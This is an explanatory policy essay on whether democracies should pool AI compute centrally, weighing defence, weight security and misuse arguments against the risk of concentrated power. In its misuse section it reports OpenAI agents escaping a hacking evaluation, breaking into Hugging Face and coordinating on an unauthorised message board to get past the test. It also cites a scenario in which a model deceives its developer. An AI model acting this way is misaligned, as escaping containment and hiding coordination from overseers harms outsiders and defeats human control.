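# Central control of AI compute by democratic governments and the risk of concentrated power

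## What it means for a democracy to control compute centrally

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It consists of specialised chips, often tens of thousands in one place, in data centres that can draw as much power as a town. Private companies hold most of it. Some people want democratic governments to take central control of these chips to defend their countries against rival states, theft, misuse and AI systems that escape human control. Others fear that whoever controls the chips could use them to get around the limits that courts, legislatures and voters place on leaders in a democracy.

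A pool is compute under one public authority that decides who uses it and for what. Some supporters favour a national pool under a single government, while others favour a shared pool that several democracies govern jointly. Critics of both would leave compute with several owners and require them to follow public rules.

### What compute does and why a state can control it

Developers need compute for training and inference. During training, a model processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Inference is running the model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but models produce so many answers that inference uses most of the total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry,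 Heim et al., 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 percent of its workload.

Training and inference compute both affect who holds power. Training compute limits who can build a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, while inference compute limits how many copies of it can work at once. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but serving a whole army or civil service takes thousands.

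More training compute has also fairly reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws" in which a model's error falls roughly as C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is a small positive constant, so each doubling of C cuts the error by the same fraction. These laws predict general error much better than they predict any particular skill, but developers have still acted on them. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Cheaper chips explain part of that growth, but most of it came from developers buying more chips.

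Data and algorithms matter too, but they are much harder for a state to get hold of. Sastry and colleagues attribute the difference to four properties of compute.

Large-scale AI compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, large at the time of the estimate, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Satellite images can reveal most data centres of that size, but they can't show what the machines inside are computing, and an owner could hide some data centres underground.

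Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut its power or network connection. A chip busy with one user's job is also unavailable to everyone else. Neither is true of a published algorithm. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

An inspector can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up how many operations each performs per second, which isn't possible with the talent of a research team.

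Finally, compute has very few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. TSMC of Taiwan held about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Sastry and colleagues graded the inputs to AI on these four properties, and they rated compute "high" on all four and no other input "high" on any.

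A government that controls compute controls frontier development and large-scale use of AI, but has much less control over small-scale use. Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and some narrow models are dangerous despite needing little of it. A thief with stolen weights can also run a few copies on modest hardware. Sastry and colleagues list centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance. A government that can cut off a criminal gang's access to compute could use the same means against a newspaper, an opposition party or a state government.

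Countries start with very unequal access to compute. Outside China, three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the compute rental market and own most of the data centres that can train large models. Participants in the debate over the European Union's AI Act remarked that the companies rich in compute were mainly American, not European. Exact national shares are harder to establish than shares of the supply chain, because most large data centres hold ordinary servers, which satellite images cannot distinguish from AI chips. Even so, the US government could build a national pool from chips that American firms already own, while a European government would first have to buy or rent most of what it wanted to pool.

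### Degrees of control

"Central control" covers arrangements that have little in common. The table runs from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Degree | What the government decides | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Which clusters and training runs companies must disclose | What to build, for whom and at what price |
| Licensing | Who may buy many chips or start a large training run, and on what conditions | The choice of projects within the licence |
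| Priority access | Which public jobs go to the front of the queue | All capacity that those jobs leave free |
| State-directed allocation | Who uses the chips, for what work and for how long | Legal title, staff and the running of the data centre |
| Public ownership | Everything an owner decides, including budget and access | Contracts to build, supply or operate |
| Single project | Which one organisation may train the most advanced models | Smaller models, and perhaps a role in the project |

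The United States has tried requiring companies to report their use of compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required them to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and to disclose the location and total computing power of very large clusters. Developers could still decide what to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

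Licensing goes further than a reporting requirement because companies need the government's permission before they act. American export controls already work this way for sales of advanced chips to foreign buyers. Critics of proposals to license large training runs domestically object that licences protect incumbents, centralise power and make it easier for the industry to capture its regulator.

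Priority access matters because chips have been scarce. Sastry and colleagues describe companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waiting months or years for large orders. The Defense Production Act lets an American president jump this queue for some defence needs. A government with this power gets chips sooner than the buyers behind it, but it is still one customer among many.

Under state-directed allocation, the government goes from buying compute to deciding how everyone uses it. Pooling begins at this stage, and the worry about concentrated power becomes much more serious because other users need the authority's consent to compute at scale. A single project goes further by barring rivals from training frontier models, whatever chips they obtain.

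Public ownership is harder to place in this order than the other degrees of control. The American and British national AI research resources and the European Union's EuroHPC programme are public investments in compute, intended partly for scientists who cannot afford commercial prices. A state that owns one research supercomputer has far less control than a state that allocates every private cluster on its territory. The important factors are the share of all compute that a public body directs and whether anyone outside it has enough left to compete.

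For the same reason, it helps to distinguish owning a firm from having authority over its chips. In August 2025 the American government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, or 433.3 million shares. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* describes the stake as passive, and a passive stake does not let officials choose who gets Intel's products. The government holds no stake in Nvidia, but the Commerce Department can approve or refuse sales of the company's advanced chips to China. Since January 2026 the department has also required a share of the proceeds from some of those sales, as Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* explains. The "golden share" in US Steel falls between these cases because it lets the government veto some corporate decisions.

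Governments can also influence companies informally, which complicates this picture. In November 2026 the White House helped bring about the return of Nvidia's ousted chief executive, Jensen Huang, although it held no shares in the company and had no statute to rely on, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A stake could add to such influence. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that a government with holdings is a referee with a personal interest in some of the teams. That seems right, so even a small passive stake deserves some scrutiny, though it gives a government much less control than deciding which jobs run in a data centre would.

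The danger of any of these arrangements depends heavily on a country's checks and balances, which are the powers of courts, legislatures, officials, states and voters to block or remove a leader. In a presidential system such as the American one, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, for fixed terms. The legislature writes the laws and the budget and can reject many of the president's nominees, but it can remove the president only through impeachment, which is slow and rarely succeeds. In a parliamentary system such as the British one, the prime minister needs the continuing support of a majority in parliament and can lose office over a single vote. But that majority usually follows the prime minister's lead, so between crises the government's bills meet less resistance than in a presidential system, and checking the government depends more on the governing party, the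 second chamber and, where they have the power, the courts. Federal countries of either kind also have states or provinces with powers of their own.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States had no national pool of compute. Most of the federal government's arrangements with the frontier companies were voluntary and covered the safety of models, not who may use which chips.

An executive order of June 2026 directed officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers. The law firm Jones Walker, in *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026), lists voluntary review of frontier models before release among the executive branch policies that Congress will probably examine, and notes that the election did not rescind the order. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, followed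 on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny, and that the White House was considering giving the scheme legal force.

Even full compliance with the Accord would not change who holds the chips. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, and according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

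The Super Intelligence Force is the body with the most potential to grow into something larger. Trump announced it on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the defence secretary. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. In mid-October, Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, described the Force as starting work and telling AI companies to report incidents. The 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or about two weeks later if counted from mid-October.

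The Force has a modest mandate. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that its charter is to review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents and to recommend stronger responses under existing authorities. Officials said that industry would remain the main means of managing risk. Nothing in that account gives the Force control of compute. But the administration can extend the Force's work or hand its functions to a permanent agency, so the report due in February matters more than the charter. The Justice Department has also set up its own task force to coordinate AI prosecutions and act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

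US politicians and AI companies have discussed public ownership of frontier developers but have not reached a deal. In June, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). One plan would have had OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. By July, OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent stake, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that month that Anthropic and the White House had held no such talks. By December, Trump was weighing a stake in Nvidia but had not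 yet raised it with the company.

These ideas are mostly about sharing the profits of AI. A fund that owned 5 percent of every frontier company would collect any dividends, but it would have no control over compute unless its terms provided for that. How the administration has made its other investments is more relevant to the fear of unchecked power. The government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato count cited by CBS News, and DeHaven says it did so without approval from Congress. By contrast, Congress had authorised the bank rescues of 2008.

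Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, with 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). From January 2027 they will control committees, subpoenas and the drafting of spending bills, but they will lack the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster in the Senate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. A hostile Congress could therefore expose a presidential compute pool, refuse it money and hold up the people nominated to run it, but could not easily outlaw it. The president, in turn, would need the same Congress to approve any pool that required a new statute or large new funds.

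Democrats do not agree on how to regulate AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals that range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI firms, like the one banks need, which would amount to licensing. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier companies to notify Congress of safety incidents within 48 hours. Voters have passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such restrictions could also affect a new public cluster, which would need land and electricity just as a private one does.

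## The case for a national pool of compute

Americans have proposed a national pool of compute since at least 2024, mostly because they expect AI to become a decisive military technology. They often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every mental task, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Most of their case will not persuade anyone who thinks AI will remain just a useful commercial tool.

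### Plans for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies could stay private and work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Defense Department, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, cloud providers and AI companies. But the government would decide how the chips were used, so this would be a national pool regardless of who legally owned them.

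Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast that the government will take over AI development. He expects Washington to move slowly until some frightening demonstration changes minds there, and then to act on a large scale, as it did in the pandemic and with the atomic bomb. In early 2020, he recalls, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows a few weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. Officials at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for work on the bomb, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter to the president. The forecast doesn't show that the government should take over, but it does affect Aschenbrenner's advice. If a takeover is coming anyway, he would rather have it early, while there is time to secure the data centres and prepare officials.

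The government has since moved some way in this direction. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a likely path from reporting and model testing, through conditions on release, to government direction of computing capacity. It argues that soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control over firms that stay private, is already under way, and that outright nationalisation remains an option in a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large training run that officials learned about too late.

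In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, the first of its 32 recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also have the defence secretary give the goods the programme needed a "DX rating", the highest priority the government can attach to an order. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, compared it to the Apollo programme in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) and said that the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch. As written, the recommendation would give the government priority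 access to chips, but not the power to allocate other buyers' chips.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed picture of full consolidation in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, leads the field with 20 percent of the world's AI compute. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and call the scenario a prediction, not a recommendation. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain discovers that its best model is deceiving it and switches to a less capable model whose reasoning people can follow. The new model speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the old one, so OpenBrain loses its lead over China.

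The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises to 50 percent, against about 10 percent for the Chinese project, and it slowly pulls ahead again. The rest of the American compute is left out because it is too scattered, needed for critical work or too hard to secure. The plan avoids a court challenge because the other companies' leaders accept token payments and agree not to sue in return for places in the merged project.

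### Defence against a rival state

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war. If he is right, and if a hostile government could build superintelligence first, the United States has strong reasons to hurry. He also thinks American chips and researchers would achieve more in one project than in several competing companies. It follows that the government should bring them together.

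The threats he has in mind include hackers better than any human defender and drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could use them. He expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. The pool's first purpose would therefore be to build defences, and he wants it to use every available chip.

People who study China disagree about how hard its government is racing to build AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also argues for a national project, points to Chinese plans for infrastructure worth roughly $250 billion, adjusted for purchasing power, as a possible first move towards a national superintelligence strategy. But Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI. The Cairo Review likewise describes the state steering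 China's AI industry towards economic growth. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI and geopolitics, called the evidence for the Commission's recommendation "threadbare" on the day the Commission published it.

Kuiken told Axios that the United States should expect surprises from China and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it is further ahead than expected. That is a good reason to prepare, especially since AI that a country builds for its factories can also help its army. But one could say the same whatever the evidence showed, so it can't settle how large a pool should be or how much domestic risk is worth accepting for it.

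A pool could also provoke the race it is meant to win. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington treats frontier AI as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see American companies as part of a national-security project and pull its own closer to the state. In *AI 2027*, the American consolidation makes China fear a permanent American lead and consider going to war over it.

Some of the defence arguments call for pooling much less than all compute. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to congressional leaders in May 2026 asking for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centres and operators under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. New models arrive every few months, but data centres take far longer to build, so an agency that waits until it needs a model will have nowhere to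 run it. Los Alamos National Laboratory could run OpenAI's o3 model because it already had a suitable supercomputer. OpenAI would profit from selling models to run on such a reserve, but the point about timing is still sound.

A government with its own reserve of compute could leave the rest of the industry alone. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that AI may turn out to be "intelligence on tap", an ingredient in thousands of products. The state could then keep its military uses secret without controlling most of the supply. To justify a national pool, Aschenbrenner needs the stronger claim that victory depends on the largest possible combined effort. Whether it does depends on how much time the extra chips would save.

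### Protection of model weights from theft

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in AI is worthless if a rival can steal it by copying a model's weights. He believes that no private company could withstand the full effort of China's intelligence services, and that only the government could provide enough protection. He concludes that frontier AI must move into a government project, and comes close to saying that security alone would justify one.

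Under the protection he describes, the government would vet the companies' researchers, monitor them constantly, have them work in rooms built for classified material and limit their freedom to leave. It would also guard the data centres against physical attack. In *AI 2027*, these measures come too late to stop China from stealing the weights of one of OpenBrain's models.

This argument gives the government a reason to guard a model, but not to control how it is used. Soldiers could guard a data centre and officials could vet its staff while the company kept deciding which jobs to run. Fewer sites would be easier to guard, but each break-in would do more damage. In *AI 2027*, centralisation helps the Chinese project reach a higher level of security sooner but also creates a single point of failure.

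### Misuse and AI systems that exceed their authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument from misuse its general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no authority can reliably settle global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

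The risk of misuse rises with the number of people who have access. If each of N holders independently misuses a technology with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, a million holders give a 63 percent chance of disaster, and ten holders give 0.001 percent. Supporters of a pool can argue that if AI is what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, or if AI helps people make one, a government should keep it in very few hands. But the formula assumes that every holder is equally dangerous, and a pool gives the remaining holder far more power to abuse. Bostrom accepts that the policing needed to prevent disaster could also serve a tyrant.

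AI systems can also cause harm that no user intended. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they escaped their test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests.

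METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files as they tried to work out how to get past the evaluation. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI concluded its alignment work (making models act as their developers intend) had failed as much as its security.

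The incident is good evidence that a leading private company could not reliably contain its own models, and that its failure could harm outsiders. It is much weaker evidence of how a government would have done. A national project would probably employ many of the same researchers and run the same models, and a defence agency would have at least as much reason to test the models' hacking skills with safeguards reduced. A large pool might also give escaping agents more shared infrastructure to exploit, unless its designers divided it carefully.

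Outsiders might also learn less about a failure in a government project. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company published a 37-page report, and the independent groups METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A classified project could have kept all of that secret.

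The better safety argument for a pool is that it would remove domestic competition. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when test results look worrying. A company that does this alone may lose its place to a domestic rival. The consolidation in *AI 2027* removes this risk. Foreign competition would remain, however, and Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle such decisions competently.

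Governments can also restrict a dangerous model without owning the chips. The Cairo Review describes how the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 after learning of a possible way around the model's safeguards. Officials did not publicly explain the evidence. The episode shows that a government can act quickly with lighter powers, and that it may do so without giving reasons others can check.

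### Command by elected governments

Aschenbrenner's fourth argument would apply even if companies were careful and had excellent security. Democracies have decided that elected governments should command military force, and he argues that superintelligence would be a military force, perhaps the strongest one. Since voters can't remove a chief executive, he thinks an elected government should command superintelligence. He compares company control to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal, and thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

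Some of the people who would lose control sympathize with this view. According to Futurism, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this was unlikely on the current course.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows both the appeal of the argument and its difficulty. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for national-security work but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review explains that the military could object that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful uses. That objection is strong on democratic grounds, because nobody elected Anthropic. Yet mass surveillance of citizens is among the abuses that critics of a pool fear most, and here a private company was the obstacle to it. Democratic principle supports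 government control only while the government answers to the law and to voters, so the argument depends on whether the pool would leave that accountability intact.

### How advocates answer the fear of abuse

When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". His answer does not explain what would keep the American government democratic once it had the technology.

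Aschenbrenner relies on the constitution and the military chain of command. He points out that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that they are stopped by laws, courts and generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders, not by private nuclear arsenals. These safeguards have lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He would involve Congress and suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, since the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. He also expects companies to develop civilian uses freely once the initial danger has passed, as Boeing did when it turned its work on bombers into airliners. The government that holds the pool would be the obvious candidate to decide when the danger has passed.

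Other advocates have less faith in existing institutions. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this" and calls for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked. The analogy is awkward because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so that chain of command restrains rogue subordinates much better than it restrains the president.

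In the hopeful version of *AI 2027*, voters depend on a small group of insiders to keep one another in check. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, controls the merged project. The full committee must approve changes to the AI systems' instructions, and every member can read the logs of what the others ask the systems to do. Some members still fantasise about taking over the world, but fear of betrayal helps hold them back. The committee gives both main parties equal AI help in the 2028 election. An opposition candidate complains that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee, and the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow.

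Aschenbrenner's answer depends on people remaining in the chain of command. A general who refuses an illegal order can stop it only if it can't be carried out without a general. Aschenbrenner notes that a company head who attempted a coup with superintelligence wouldn't need the employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of the head of a government project that had automated its staff. If AI systems also did the work of soldiers and intelligence analysts, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

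### Public ownership for the sake of accountability

Some supporters of public control in 2026 cared little about beating China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders proposed that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lose faith in them. They want AI to serve the public instead of shareholders. They would split each company in two. Research would go to national laboratories overseen by Congress, which already manages $200 billion of research and development. Data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices.

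Their plan differs from Aschenbrenner's on almost every point that affects the concentration of power. He wants secrecy and a single chain of command, while they want open models and data centres with many different owners. They would limit training according to its cost and public benefit, and they call the goal of replacing people with AGI fanciful and antisocial. They also say that free and Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only a few months. If so, pooling American chips would do little to keep slightly older capabilities away from criminals, which weakens the argument that a pool is needed to prevent misuse.

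In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize AI companies without paying their owners or waiting for the companies to fail, using the Defense Production Act as leverage. He sees this as a question of sovereignty and argues that the public must take a weapon of mass destruction away from a few very rich men. He objects in particular to a draft bill in which, by his account, Anthropic proposes that regulators block a model only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

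Ackerman agrees with Aschenbrenner that company heads should not command such a technology, but his aim is to break their power over the public. He is also hostile to the security agencies that Aschenbrenner would bring in, and warns that the AI industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". A seizure under the Defense Production Act would begin with the president, who also commands those agencies. Unless Congress put the companies under a more independent body, Ackerman's plan could give control of them to the security agencies he distrusts.

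## The case for a pool shared by several democracies

Supporters of a shared pool want foreign governments to have a say in its use, so that restraining the leader who commands it doesn't depend on one country's institutions alone, as it would with a national pool. If several democracies combined their money, chips and researchers, they could in principle defend themselves at least as well as any of them could alone. A leader who wanted to use the pool against the constitution at home would need the partners' help or have to overcome their resistance.

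### How partners could restrain a leader

An elected leader who wants to stay in power illegally can dismiss, prosecute or threaten officials at home, but has much less power over a foreign government. Partners with votes can refuse to approve a use of the pool. Partners with chips on their soil can switch them off, and partners who hold part of an encrypted copy of the model weights can stop anyone from unlocking it. To capture the pool, the leader has to win over enough partners or overcome these barriers without their help.

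Sharing control only works as a check if the partners must consent to the uses that would help a leader seize power, such as domestic surveillance. The partners also have to notice the abuse and care enough about another country's democracy to act, even if they might lose their own access to AI. An alliance could easily give its members a say over the training of each new model but not over how one member's police use it.

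*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI progress speeds up enough, the first AGI project could become so powerful that it would in effect govern the world. A government could still restrain a company in its country that built AGI, but a government project would answer to no higher authority at home. If several governments had real control over the project and one became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

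The philosopher William MacAskill adds two reasons in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). First, each country will fear that the others might disempower it, so each will demand checks before it joins. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting to be an autocrat, the chance that at least five of them did would be about 0.09 percent.

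That calculation gives every country one vote, and its result depends heavily on the voting rules. If one country has more than half of the votes, it decides every simple-majority question by itself, and the risk goes back to 10 percent. Leaders' ambitions also aren't independent, since political movements spread across borders and some allies would hesitate to defy the country that protects them.

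### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill has a detailed plan for a shared pool, including voting shares. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and some countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build its models.

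Only countries could vote, and their votes would be based on how much of the project they owned. The United States would own 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to new members, companies and individuals. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not accept less.

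The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include what goals and limits to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision.

The requirement to win over the founders is the main check on the United States here, but MacAskill leaves it out of the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the same proposal. If companies bought the whole 23 percent as non-voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote. That would be enough to pass a major decision without any partner's support, unless the treaty counted non-voting shares towards the total.

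MacAskill based the scheme on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964, as he and Rose Hadshar recount in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Voting shares depended on expected use, so the United States started with 60.1 percent. New members diluted that share, but the rules kept it from falling below 50.5 percent.

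Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which meant that at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the country used the system.

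Intelsat shows that a dominant country can agree to give up its majority. But the Americans agreed because they expected their technical lead to shrink, and they cared most about the early choices. With AGI, the early years might determine everything that follows. The draft treaty postpones permanent arrangements until five years after the project builds AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. If the United States could run a superintelligence by itself by then, its partners would have little bargaining power. Intelsat's members also never had to share command of a military system, because armed forces kept their own classified satellites.

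### Other pools and supply agreements

In an earlier and more ambitious proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) wanted a single institution to do all of the world's advanced AI development. Member states would make cloud companies block any training run outside it above a suggested threshold of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's executive order later required companies to report. The consortium's researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones, and stop if they could not prove those models safe.

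Under the proposal, the consortium would be open to every country, and the United States and China could lead it. It would be based somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which would keep the hardware away from the strongest members. But the proposal does not specify how members would vote. A follow-up, *Taking control* (2023), claims that the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. That claim is hard to support without a voting rule, especially when many of the members would not be democracies. If somebody did capture the consortium, fewer rivals would remain outside to resist than under the other plans for a pool.

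*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership, closer to MacAskill's project, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would pool compute for frontier training runs. It also suggests a treaty under which countries without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import advanced chips. The two ideas are separable, since the treaty would only control who can buy compute.

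*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) relies entirely on this second kind of power. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe proposes that they regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, particularly poorer ones, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. A country that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and software. Companies would keep their data centres, and each government would enforce common standards on its own territory.

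O'Keefe hopes the allies would also agree on procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful members. But those procedures would apply to trade in chips, and he admits his framework probably works best when private companies do most frontier development. A state might regulate its companies faithfully but go easy on its own military project. If an American president took over the country's data centres, the allies could stop sending new equipment, but they would have no vote on how the president used the equipment already there.

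Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a looser alliance, which he called an "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure their chip supply, deny advanced chips to adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority, while offering its benefits to countries that joined them. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is "fundamentally flawed" and against American security interests. His main worry is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so winning the race would not help.

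Another gap in the entente is that it protects democracies from autocracies but not from their own leaders. Amodei addressed this danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. His main concern about autonomous weapons and AI that makes strategic decisions was that there would be too few "fingers on the button". A shared pool could add people from other countries to those in control. Unless the allies agree on a way to enforce Amodei's rule, each democracy would have to restrain itself.

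Existing alliances mostly deal with supply. Pax Silica is an American-led group that tries to secure the chips, minerals and other inputs that AI needs. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes how Israel and Qatar both joined it within 48 hours in January 2026. Qatar is a monarchy, so members don't have to be democracies, and joining doesn't give them a vote on what American data centres do.

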